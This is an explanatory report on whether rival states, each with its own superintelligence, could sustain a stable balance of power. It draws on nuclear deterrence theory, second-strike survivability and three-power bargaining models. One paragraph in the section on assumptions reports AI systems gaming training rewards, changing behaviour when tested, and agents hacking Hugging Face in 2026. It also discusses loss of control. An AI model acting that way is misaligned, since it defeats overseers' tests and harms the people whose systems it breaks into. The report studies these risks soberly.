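# Could several states, each with its own superintelligence, keep a stable balance of power?

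## The question, its terms and the argument to be tested

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including research, strategy and weapons design. Nobody has built one. If one state does, others may follow, and two or more rivals could then each control a superintelligence. Nuclear weapons offer a partial precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought an all-out war, and many strategists credit deterrence, meaning that each side expected to lose more by attacking than it could gain. Whether states with superintelligences could deter each other in the same way, and for how long, is disputed.

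### The terms

A superintelligence would be more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that the gap between a superintelligence and a human could be as wide as the gap between a human and a frog. Such a system would be better at working out how to find enemy submarines than the research staff of every navy combined, and the same system could also draft treaties.

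A *controlled superintelligence* reliably does what the state that owns it wants. If a government orders it to drop a half-finished weapon design, it stops work and does not secretly continue on another computer. The state must also be able to use its control. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, points out that people who hold control in name but cannot exercise it have lost it. A minister who signs every plan because nobody in the ministry can follow the reasoning is at best a borderline case of control.

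In a *multipolar world*, two or more states hold comparable power and none can dictate to the rest. This report counts two-state cases such as the Cold War as multipolar, though scholars of international relations would call them bipolar. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, describes AI today as having two unequal poles. The United States produced forty notable models in 2024 to China's fifteen, and in May 2025 it had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance (the computing power of linked AI chips) to China's 15 percent. Whether the two countries' power is comparable despite this five-to-one gap depends on how much a lead in computing adds to a state's power.

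The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term *singleton*. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent threats to its own supremacy and effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, as would a democratic world republic and, less obviously, a universal, self-enforcing moral code.

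A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. People dispute the usual example, the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949. In an online discussion that Katja Grace opened with *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one commenter thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly replacing the bombs it used. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have responded to the loss of a few cities by overrunning the rest of Europe. Such a lead is hard to recognise even in hindsight, and a government would have to judge in advance whether a rival was about to get one.

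### Where the question comes from

Bostrom had already described most of the problem in a note on singletons, or single powers at the top of the world order, published in a philosophy journal in 2006. He listed arms races among the dangers that a world with many independent powers at the top might be unable to remove, and added that they are costly even when no war follows. He also gave the case against a singleton. Other states can overtake a state that goes bad, invade it or take in its emigrants, but if a singleton goes bad, so does the whole civilisation. He thought intelligent life from Earth would more likely than not form a singleton eventually.

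His book *Superintelligence* (2014) took the matter up in two chapters. One considers whether the first project to reach superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, which depends largely on timing. In Bostrom's example, a project needs a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, and the leader starts six months before its rival. Nine of those twelve months are spent reaching the "crossover", after which the system itself does most of the work of its own improvement. The leader therefore has a strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover, even though the two projects overlap. For comparison, the Soviet atomic bomb came four years after the American one. The researcher Paul Christiano, commenting in Grace's discussion, agreed that very fast change would produce a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise.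 Otherwise, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

The other chapter deals with multipolar outcomes. Its opening pages, covered in the reading guide *Superintelligence 17*, are about wages, capital and population in an economy full of cheap digital workers. The contest for power comes later in the chapter. According to a reader's blog summary, also titled *Superintelligence* (2020), Bostrom allows that a second technological transition could give one of several superintelligent systems a decisive advantage, and he considers a treaty that would unite the powers and spare them wars and arms races. If he is right, the next breakthrough could still upset a balance of power that survived the arrival of superintelligence.

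### What the question takes for granted

The question makes the strong assumption that each state will control its own system as long as it takes care. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee such control. Rendall and colleagues review evidence that current systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of the rewards used to train them, and that they can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour in response. They cite investigations of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also cite a 2023 survey in which forty percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI, superintelligent or not, would emerge by 2043. Even a system that shares its designers' aims at first could later drift away from them, particularly if it has to compete with powerful systems that have other aims, as it could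 in a world of rival states.

The question simply assumes that each state will control its own superintelligence. That assumption is political as well as technical, since private firms, not governments, build the leading American systems. Segal puts private American investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, compared with roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. In late 2025 and early 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, one of those firms, over the use of the company's AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Bostrom expected governments to nationalise any project on their soil that looked close to superintelligence, and they may do so.

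The balance between states hardly matters if nobody can control a superintelligence, so it is reasonable to assume here that careful owners can. Progress on the technical problem of control would still not tell us whether several owners could live with one another.

The assumption also changes who makes the decisions. Bostrom lists motives that might keep a human organisation from using a decisive advantage. States tend to avoid huge gambles (a state will not typically stake all its territory on a one-in-ten chance of a tenfold expansion), and conspirators have to worry that a smaller group among them will turn on the rest. He doubts that such motives would restrain an AI acting for itself. If the AI obeys a state, they still have some effect, at least while people make the decisions.

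### The argument against a lasting balance

The case that such a balance must eventually break draws on several authors. Put together, it has five premises.

1. Rivals are restrained only while each can punish an attack.
2. Superintelligence makes that ability insecure, or makes states believe that it is insecure.
3. Leads can grow so fast that a state falling behind has reason to attack early.
4. One state's loss of control over its superintelligence endangers every state, and threats do not prevent accidents.
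5. Small yearly risks add up.

The conclusion is that the balance ends, sooner or later, in war, in a singleton or in loss of control.

Premise 1 is ordinary deterrence theory. Deterrence between nuclear powers depends on the ability to retaliate after absorbing the enemy's best attack, and when both sides have this ability, theorists speak of mutual assured destruction. Premise 2 concerns machines that might take this ability away, for instance by locating hidden submarines. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could thwart such attempts even by a superintelligence. The premise includes a clause about belief because a government that wrongly thinks its missiles are exposed may still fire early in a crisis.

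Premise 3 rests on an expectation that technology will advance very quickly. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI able to substitute for human researchers would drive a century of technological progress in a decade. At that pace, a state one year behind could face weapons that would previously have taken it ten years to match. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that such a gap gives whoever is on course to come second a strong incentive to disrupt the race before the leader finishes.

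The event in premise 4 can happen without anyone choosing it. Deterrence gives a government a reason not to order an attack, but a government whose system escapes its control has not ordered anything. Threats might still push governments to take more care beforehand, but they cannot deter an accident.

Premise 5 assumes that the chance of a breakdown, *p*, is the same every year and that one year's luck does not affect the next. The chance of at least one breakdown in *n* years is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, so a yearly risk of 1 percent becomes 63 percent over a century. *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) applies the same kind of calculation to the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of human extinction or irreversible social collapse this century. If that risk stayed the same every century, it would reach 84 percent over a thousand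 years, even though the risk in any single year would be less than 0.2 percent.

The argument assumes that the yearly risk stays roughly constant. A risk of 1 percent in the first year that halves every year afterwards never adds up to more than about 2 percent, however long the balance lasts. So premise 5 supports the conclusion only if the yearly risk does not fall towards zero fast enough to keep the total low. Jebari and Adler themselves expect the risk of extinction to fall, because they think institutions of world government will probably emerge.

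The conclusion depends on premise 5 because the other premises describe only how a balance *could* break. A state may have reason to attack and still not do it. Between 1945 and 1949 the United States could foresee losing its nuclear monopoly, and Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who advocated launching or threatening a first strike, but the United States did not attack. To show that a balance *will* break, the argument relies on the same dangers recurring year after year.

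Premise 5 proves nothing by itself, because adding up risks of zero gives zero. At least one other premise has to supply a recurring danger. Premise 4 can do this by itself. Premise 1 only states what restraint depends on, so it doesn't supply a danger alone, but together with premise 2 it implies the danger of a first strike. Premise 3 also depends on premise 1, because the reason to fear falling behind is that a state far enough behind can no longer punish anyone.

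So refuting one premise may not be enough to show that the balance would last. Proof that submarines would stay hidden, for example, would answer much of premise 2 but none of premise 4. Anyone defending a lasting balance has to show that all these dangers are close to zero, or that their combined risk falls quickly enough over time. The conclusion is also less grim than it sounds, because Bostrom defines "singleton" broadly. A balance that "ends in a singleton" may end in conquest, or in a treaty that the former rivals set up together and can enforce.

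### The main camps

Writers disagree about whether several powers would remain at all. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, and that the United States must therefore win. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, considers a multipolar outcome more likely, citing diminishing returns to intelligence, physical limits on hardware growth and narrow gaps between competitors. The economist Robin Hanson has argued for the multipolar side for years. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, allows for a middle case, in which a singleton is technically possible but political or other factors stand in its way.

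A second group takes the rivalry as given and asks how to manage it. Under one proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, states would deter bids for dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to put safety and cooperation ahead of racing, and do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposes delaying superintelligence to 2040 and spreading power across more companies and countries.

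Other writers expect, or want, an end to the anarchy among states. Jebari and Adler trace this view to the "nuclear one-worlders" of the 1940s, such as James Burnham, who thought the atomic bomb would either destroy civilisation or lead to a world empire with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Alexander Wendt, a theorist of international relations, considers a world state inevitable and guesses that it will take about 200 years. Daniel Deudney thinks states would be better protected by binding themselves in a federal arrangement than by forming a world state. Under this arrangement, several separate authorities would have to agree before anyone could use the most destructive weapons.

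## What makes a balance of power stable

A balance of power can be "stable" in four senses. The first is that every state survives, even if the states often fight and take territory from each other. The second is *crisis stability*, which means that no state has a reason to strike first when war seems possible. The third is *arms-race stability*, which means that no state has a reason to build more weapons, or build them faster, because a rival might. The fourth is that the arrangement lasts.

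A balance can have one kind of stability and lack another. Russia, Prussia and Austria stayed roughly in balance while they divided up all of Poland in three partitions between 1772 and 1795. Two countries that each have a thousand missiles in the open are evenly matched but have no crisis stability, because whichever fires first can destroy the other's missiles on the ground. The conclusion of the argument against a lasting balance is about duration, but the premises are largely about crises and arms races.

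### Survival among three states

*The Balance of Power* (1989), by Niou, Ordeshook and Rose, uses formal models to study the survival of states. It distinguishes system stability, in which no state faces a loss of sovereignty, from resource stability, in which the distribution of wealth and power shifts only because some economies do better than others. The chapter *System stability and the balance of power* concludes that both are possible.

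*Less Filling, Tastes Great* (Niou and Ordeshook 1994) starts with three states that hold 120, 100 and 80 units of power. Power here is a single resource that every state wants, and the side with more of it wins a war. Any two states together hold at least 180 units and can defeat the third. A state with more than 150 of the 300 units would outweigh the other two combined, and no coalition could stop it.

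One state, chosen at random, moves first and can either pass or make a threat. Suppose the state with 120 units proposes to the state with 100 that they destroy the weakest state, which has 80, and end up with 150 each. If the partner agrees, the weakest state can either offer one of the attackers an alliance against the other or give the strongest state 30 units, which leaves the three with 150, 100 and 50. The strongest state accepts the 30 units because it gets as much as it would have from the war, without having to fight.

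The game stops there, because the leader holds exactly half of the power. The other two together can match it but not beat it. Neither should help the leader destroy the other, since the helper would then be alone with a state that holds more than half of all the power. All three states survive, so the example has system stability, but it lacks resource stability because the weakest has lost more than a third of its power.

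When three states hold 120, 100 and 80 units of power, the weakest survives because the others may need it. The state with 100 can defeat the state with 120 if the weakest joins it. Now suppose that four states hold 100, 100, 90 and 10. Any two of the larger states can win without the smallest, and none of them can win with only the smallest as an ally. The three larger states therefore don't need it, and they can divide it among themselves without any of them exceeding 150, half the total, much as Poland's neighbours divided Poland.

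With only two states, one has more than half of the power unless they are exactly equal, and in this model the larger would conquer the smaller. But the United States had a bigger economy than the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War and did not conquer it, so a balance between two unequal states must depend on something the model leaves out.

Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, claim only that a balance of power protects every state's sovereignty in at least one abstract world, which they compare to the frictionless planes of introductory physics. In that world, every state knows how much power the others have. Governments with superintelligences would find this much harder to judge, since nobody knows how much military power a given lead in computing would bring. The weakest state in the model also survives by handing over part of its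 strength. A real state could hand over chips or territory, but if a rival's lead consists of better research, there may be no transfer that restores the balance.

States could also promise to defend whichever of them comes under attack, an arrangement called collective security. Niou and Ordeshook, in *Realism Versus Neoliberalism*, find that this protects every state's sovereignty, which a balance of power does not guarantee. States could then try to get richer without worrying about how their wealth compares with their neighbours'. But collective security is more fragile than a balance of power, because a group of states might gain by breaking the agreement together, and a state that promised to defend a victim may prefer not to fight when the attack comes.

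### Deterrence and the secure second strike

Deterrence can protect a state that would lose a war. Let *q* be the chance of retaliation as the attacker estimates it, *D* the damage that retaliation would do and *G* the gain from a successful attack. The attacker has reason to hold back when

*q* × *D* > *G*.

If a government values the conquest of its neighbour at 10 and the loss of its own cities at 1,000, a chance of retaliation above 1 percent is enough to deter it. So deterrence can work between very unequal states. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that the United States might win an all-out war with China, but would not risk the destruction of a major American city to do so.

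The condition is harder to meet when victory is worth more. If victory would bring a decisive strategic advantage, and with it permanent safety from every rival, the same government might value it at 500. The chance of retaliation would then have to exceed 50 percent. The defender can also reduce the gain that the attacker expects. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two ways to deter an attacker: convince it that the attack will probably fail, or that the consequences will be unacceptable even if the attack succeeds. Missile defences and bunkers reduce the expected gain by making the attack more likely to fail.

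The inequality assumes that an attacker who holds back loses nothing. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the RAND analyst Wohlstetter (1958) argued that deterrence depends on how the risks of attacking compare with the risks of waiting. He imagined Soviet leaders who faced a disastrous defeat in a smaller war or a revolt spreading through their satellite states, or who feared an American attack. If *L* is the loss they expect from waiting, they have reason to hold back only when *q* × *D* > *G* + *L*. A threat that deters attack in calm times may therefore be too weak in a crisis, when each side's fear of a surprise attack makes waiting look dangerous.

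Most of Wohlstetter's essay is about *q*. It disputes the view, common at the time, that a few hydrogen bombs on each side made war impossible. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that if the Russians had ten thousand missiles with warheads and the Americans had ten obsolete bombers with ten bombs, only a madman would attack. Wohlstetter replied that the bombers would almost certainly never take off. Even if the Americans spread them over ten sites and sheltered them heavily, each would have about a one in a million chance of surviving the attack aimed at it, so the chance that at least one survived would be about one in 100,000.

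Suppose the same country has ten submarines instead, and each has an even chance of staying hidden and firing. The chance that at least one retaliates is 1 − 0.5^10, or 99.9 percent. The force is no larger than before, but an attacker can no longer expect to escape retaliation. This calculation assumes that each submarine's chance of staying hidden and firing is independent of the others', but a new detection method that found one might find all ten.

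The ability to retaliate, or *secure second strike*, depends on having forces that survive an attack, not on equal numbers. Buying more of a vulnerable weapon is a poor substitute. By Wohlstetter's estimate, a single $16 million missile could destroy an unprotected squadron of bombers that cost half a billion dollars over five years. Even after he allowed for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one.

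Survival is only one of six hurdles that he thought a retaliatory force had to clear. The force must

- operate safely and affordably in peacetime,
- survive the attack,
- receive a decision to retaliate,
- reach enemy territory,
- get past the enemy's air and missile defences, and
- destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation.

A weapon that does well at one hurdle may do badly at another. The Polaris submarine was hard to find, but its crew might never receive the order to fire, and its small missiles could carry few decoys to confuse enemy defences. If a weapon has a 90 percent chance of clearing each of the five wartime hurdles, its chance of clearing all five is only 59 percent. An enemy can also look for the weakest point. In one of Wohlstetter's examples, five half-megaton weapons could kill half the people of an unsheltered city of 900,000, but killing half would take about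 sixty if the city had strong shelters, and perhaps more than a thousand if the shelters were deep in rock.

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) requires each side to have a secure second strike, and governments have partly accepted its logic. Katzke and Futerman cite a 1990 joint statement in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to remove incentives for a nuclear first strike and to prioritize weapons that would survive one. Chinese strategists speak of "asymmetric strategic stability", which requires each power to remain vulnerable to the other but does not require arsenals of the same size.

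Wohlstetter denied that such a balance would be automatically stable. The physicist Patrick Blackett had written in 1956 that it was fairly safe to disregard the possibility of a secret invention completely changing the military situation. A few pages later, Blackett wrote that a hydrogen bomb was unlikely to be made small enough for an intercontinental missile. By the time Wohlstetter replied, it was widely known that these missiles would carry hydrogen warheads. If a Nobel laureate with wartime experience of military research could so badly misjudge what human inventors would do, a general staff would have little hope of listing everything that a rival's superintelligence might invent.

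MAD should in principle also bring arms-race stability, because a country with a hundred warheads safe at sea loses little if its rival goes from one thousand warheads to two thousand. Fujimoto and Benz recount that both superpowers nevertheless went on deploying bigger weapons, putting several warheads on each missile and improving their defences. The resulting instability led to treaties that limited missile defences and cut the arsenals.

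Stability is hard to achieve partly because a cautious defender and a would-be attacker may buy the same things. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a contemporary response to Wohlstetter, agreed that deterrence depends on what would be left after an attack, and concluded that American strength had to be "overwhelming — not marginal". A Soviet planner who saw such a force could not be sure that it was only for retaliation.

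### What the nuclear record supports

*The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Waltz, 1981) made the best-known case that nuclear weapons stabilise. Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international relations, thought their slow spread to more countries might even be good, and in *Nuclear myths and political realities* (1990) he called them "a tremendous force for peace". Leaders who go to war with conventional weapons can hope to win, or at least to lose only a province. When both sides have nuclear weapons, neither can be confident of gaining anything worth the risk. Waltz thought this made leaders cautious, and that even a small arsenal could protect a state if some of it would survive an attack.

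The political scientist Scott Sagan disagreed. In their joint book, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz argues that the spread of the weapons makes war less likely because a war would do more damage, while Sagan argues that it makes the world less stable because of how military organisations behave. A government may want only to deter, but the armed forces that look after its weapons work by routine, have interests of their own and sometimes hide their mistakes. A war could therefore start by accident or miscalculation even though no government would gain from it.

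Two false alarms show what Sagan was worried about. On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Interceptor aircraft took off before officers checked the radars and satellites directly and found that no missiles were coming. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system showed that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more than five and reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had probably caused the false reading.

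Waltz's supporters can point out that neither alarm led to a launch. People who knew what a nuclear war would mean looked for another explanation, as Waltz expected. But the 1979 alarm came from a system for keeping the force ready, and in 1983 much depended on one officer's judgement. Deterrence gave both governments a reason not to attack, but it did nothing to prevent the false alarms.

Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate between Waltz and Sagan "a completely unfair fight", because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz has to be right every time. This is a fair point about whether the peace will last, but less so about Waltz's claim that a world with nuclear weapons is better than the alternatives. If the weapons prevented two or three wars on the scale of the Second World War, they might have saved lives on balance even if an accident one day destroyed a city,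 but not if it led to a full nuclear exchange.

Nuclear deterrence does not prevent all fighting either. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, fought for several days in May 2025 and that Indian aircraft struck deep inside Pakistan. Neither country used its nuclear weapons. This fits Waltz's view that nuclear powers stop short of nuclear war, but it also shows that they sometimes take the first steps towards it.

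Two features of Waltz's argument make it hard to transfer to superintelligence. He expected nuclear weapons to spread slowly, and by his count only seven states had acquired them in 35 years, which gave nuclear states time to get used to one another. If AI compresses a century of technological progress into a decade, states will not have that time. His argument also depends on leaders knowing roughly what would happen to their cities, which they did because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. A weapon that a superintelligence has just designed and nobody has used may not frighten a rival in the same way, and its owner may be too optimistic about it.

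### Three or more powers

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz argued that a world with two great powers is safer than a world with many. Each of the two knows its main rival and can counter it by building up its own strength. When there are several, each depends on allies who may desert it, and a government can easily misjudge who will fight on which side.

Later work on three-power systems seems to conflict. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* (2024) argues that they are more warlike than systems with two powers or many. In the three historical periods it examines, including the Three Kingdoms of third-century China, the two weaker powers usually allied against the strongest, and when one power suddenly declined, the other two had a strong incentive to race each other for the spoils. But Wagner's *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* uses a formal model to show that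 systems of two to five states can be stable, and that three is in one well-defined sense the most stable number.

The two results may be compatible, because they concern different kinds of stability. Wagner's model is about whether states survive, and three states can fight one another for decades without any of them disappearing. But a single war between states with superintelligences might be the last, so evidence about how often wars happen matters more here. Three cases from before the industrial age are limited evidence, though.

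*More Dangerous Than Dyads* (Gallop, 2016) gives a more general reason for concern. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would do 20 worth of damage to each. Each can expect 30 from fighting (half of 100, minus the damage), so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than 30. If they know each other's strength and can keep their promises, they have no reason to fight. Gallop shows that this result depends on there being only two states. With three, war can be an equilibrium, meaning that no state could do better by changing only its own behaviour, even when all of them know each other's strength and can keep their promises.

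Bargains among three states are fragile. Suppose any two states can impose a division of 100 units of territory on the third. If A and B take 50 each, C can offer A 60 and keep 40. B, now left with nothing, can offer C 50 and keep the other 50. However the states divide the territory, some pair can do better by making a new deal.

Three powers also have difficulty agreeing on how many weapons are enough. Two rivals can both be content with equal arsenals. But suppose three states have *a*, *b* and *c* warheads, and each wants at least as many as the other two combined, in case they attack together. Then *a* ≥ *b* + *c* and *b* ≥ *a* + *c*. Adding these gives 0 ≥ 2*c*, so the third state can have no warheads. The same reasoning applies to the other two, so all three can be satisfied only if none of them has any warheads.

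The difficulty shrinks if states want only a secure second strike. A state that wants 100 surviving warheads for each of two enemies needs 200 to survive an attack. It needs 223 in total if they are on submarines and an attack would destroy one in ten, but 2,000 if they are in silos and an attack would destroy nine in ten. In the second case, each rival sees an arsenal far larger than anyone would need to deter it alone. Three-way deterrence is therefore most dangerous where forces are vulnerable. A technology that exposed hidden weapons would worsen a three-way arms race and also tempt states to strike first.

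Governments already face a version of this problem. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. According to Perry World House, the limits were not extended partly because of the war in Ukraine and partly because Americans worried that an arsenal limited by agreement with Russia would be too small now that China is building up its own. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference also ended without agreement in May 2026.

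Several states are strengthening their forces. In March 2026 France announced plans for a larger arsenal, and in July China tested a missile in the Pacific. The United States is pursuing a large missile defence programme called Golden Dome. Such defences may worry rivals even if built only for protection, because they lower the chance that retaliation gets through.

Perry World House doubts that the superpower treaties can be adapted to three nuclear peers, and sees more promise in agreements about military AI. It thinks the objection that AI changes too quickly for treaties is often exaggerated, since armed forces take years to absorb new technology. But a superintelligence that could redesign training, supply and doctrine itself, instead of leaving this to human organisations, might remove much of that delay.

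### How long a balance lasts

On the same assumptions as before, a constant yearly risk *h* and independent years, the chance that a balance lasts *T* years is

(1 − *h*)^*T*.

If the balance has a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year, it has about a 37 percent chance of lasting a century and an even chance of lasting 69 years. For a 90 percent chance of lasting a century, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.1 percent, and for the same chance of lasting a thousand years, about 0.01 percent.

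We cannot tell from the nuclear record which of these figures is realistic. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have avoided nuclear war for the 77 years since 1949, when both first had nuclear weapons. If the yearly risk of war had been 4 percent, the chance of avoiding it for that long would have been only about 4 percent, so the risk was probably lower. But the chance would have been 46 percent with a yearly risk of 1 percent, and 93 percent with a yearly risk of 0.1 percent. Neither risk would make 77 years of peace surprising, though they imply very different chances of avoiding war for several centuries. The false alarms of 1979 and 1983 suggest that the risk was not negligible, but we cannot estimate it from them because nobody knows how close either came to causing a launch.

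More powers may also mean more ways for the balance to fail. Two states form one pair of rivals, three form three pairs and five form ten. If each pair separately had a 1 percent chance of war every year, three powers would have only about a 5 percent chance of getting through a century without a war. This is only a rough guide, because some pairs are more hostile than others, some may be allies, and their risks of war are not independent.

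*Beyond Waltz's Nuclear World*, a 2009 reply to Waltz, argues that fear of nuclear destruction cannot be a permanent basis for international order. It recommends building trust between nuclear-armed states, and looks to "security communities", groups of countries that no longer expect to fight one another. France and Germany fought three wars between 1870 and 1945 and now belong to such a group, which they did not achieve by making their threats more reliable. Fear may keep the yearly risk of war low, but this kind of trust might continue to reduce it over time.

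## Whether nuclear retaliation would survive superintelligence

Premise 2 of the argument against a lasting balance is that superintelligence would make states' ability to retaliate insecure, or make states believe it was insecure. To escape nuclear retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy the enemy's weapons before launch, intercept them in flight, or keep the order to fire from reaching them. Strategists call attacks on an enemy's weapons rather than its cities *counterforce*.

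Superintelligence could give a state a large advantage without defeating its rivals' nuclear deterrents. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its rivals even though their nuclear deterrents still work, from a "strategic monopoly", in which it upends the nuclear balance and can impose its will on them. In Senate testimony based partly on a paper he wrote with his RAND colleague Joel Predd, Mitre (2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*) warns of a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot launch a cyberattack in return. The victim might still have nuclear-armed submarines at sea, so this weapon would not bring a strategic monopoly unless it also disabled the victim's nuclear forces.

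James Fearon makes the fullest case against premise 2, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He means it to cover superintelligence as well as AGI. He starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's point, made in the 1960s, that nuclear weapons changed politics because a state can use them to destroy enemy cities without first defeating the enemy's army. North Korea has less than half South Korea's population and about 7 percent of America's. Before 1945, such a country would have needed a powerful ally to be safe from a determined great power. Today, North Korea's small nuclear force makes invading it extremely dangerous, however rich the invader is.

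Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear escalation. A state with a weaker army can win if it cares more about the outcome. So even if a superintelligence made its owner much richer and much better at conventional war, the owner might still be unable to conquer a nuclear-armed rival. Conquest would require either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence, and Fearon thinks neither is likely.

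### Finding and destroying the weapons

The main evidence on the other side comes from older technology. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued that better missiles and sensors were already undermining states' ability to hide and protect their arsenals. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, their summary of the article for the journal International Security, lists three ways states have protected nuclear weapons: putting them in reinforced silos and bunkers, moving and hiding them, and building many of them.

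Accurate missiles have made silos much less safe. Lieber and Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 percent chance now. If each warhead succeeds or fails independently, an attacker in 1985 needed 49 warheads for a 99 percent chance of destroying one silo, and now needs two. For 200 silos, the number needed has fallen from 9,800 to 400. These figures are rough, since one warhead's explosion can interfere with the next, but silos alone no longer guarantee retaliation.

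The remaining way to protect nuclear weapons is to hide them. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press point out that the United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can send their data to commanders much faster. Putting missiles on submarines doesn't guarantee their safety either, since American forces trailed every Soviet ballistic missile submarine on patrol during parts of the Cold War.

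In *New Era or New Error?*, Snyder and Pelopidas (2019) replied that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid reason to think America's missile submarines were vulnerable. The Soviet example is therefore limited evidence, because other navies' submarines may be much harder to find than the Soviet ones that could be tracked for a time. Lieber and Press concede that states can still protect their nuclear forces from a disarming strike, but claim that this is becoming harder, especially for weaker countries.

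Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI would expose the nuclear forces that better sensors have already made harder to conceal. They imagine a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide, and systems that locate every mobile launcher on land. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute describes how AI might find submarines. A submarine leaves traces, such as slight changes in water temperature and swirls in its wake, that are usually too faint to distinguish from the background. An advanced AI might combine readings from many sensors, recognise the pattern and predict where the submarine would go next.

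But it could do this only with data that sensors had collected. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, report on three RAND workshops held in 2017 with specialists in AI and nuclear security. They thought one could make a good technical case that even advanced AI would struggle to track every launcher, because of gaps in the data. If a truck leaves a tunnel under thick cloud and no sensor registers it, a more intelligent computer has no more data about the truck's movements, though it may be able to narrow the search by ruling out roads the truck could not use.

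The workshop participants disagreed about who would win this contest. One group, mostly nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. A second group included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, in which one AI system learns to produce fakes that fool another. This group thought that most machine learning methods are inherently vulnerable to being fooled, so states would always be able to mislead a tracker. The nuclear specialists were thus more worried than the people who knew most about AI. Neither group was considering a superintelligence, which might be much harder to fool.

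A threatened state could also move its forces to places where the enemy can't easily look. Fearon mentions bombers kept in the air, buried stores of spare weapons, and a colleague's suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. Enemy submarines could not follow them there, although satellites might still track them.

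### The chance of destroying every launcher

An attacker may have to destroy every weapon, because one survivor can destroy a city. If each of *N* launchers is hidden independently and an attack has a chance *k* of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all of them is

*k*^*N*.

An attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 200 launchers has only about a 13 percent chance of destroying them all. If the chance for each launcher rises to 99.9 percent, the chance of destroying all 200 rises to about 82 percent.

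| Chance of destroying each launcher | All of 20 | All of 50 | All of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.5% | less than one in a billion |
| 99% | 82% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 95% | 82% |

Once an attacker is very likely to destroy each launcher, small improvements matter a great deal. Against a defender with 200 launchers, raising the success rate per launcher from 99 to 99.9 percent would cut the chance of retaliation from 87 to 18 percent. The number of launchers also matters, which is why Lieber and Press oppose further cuts in nuclear arsenals. At a success rate of 99 percent, a treaty that reduced each side from 200 launchers to 50 would raise the chance of a completely successful first strike from 13 to 61 percent.

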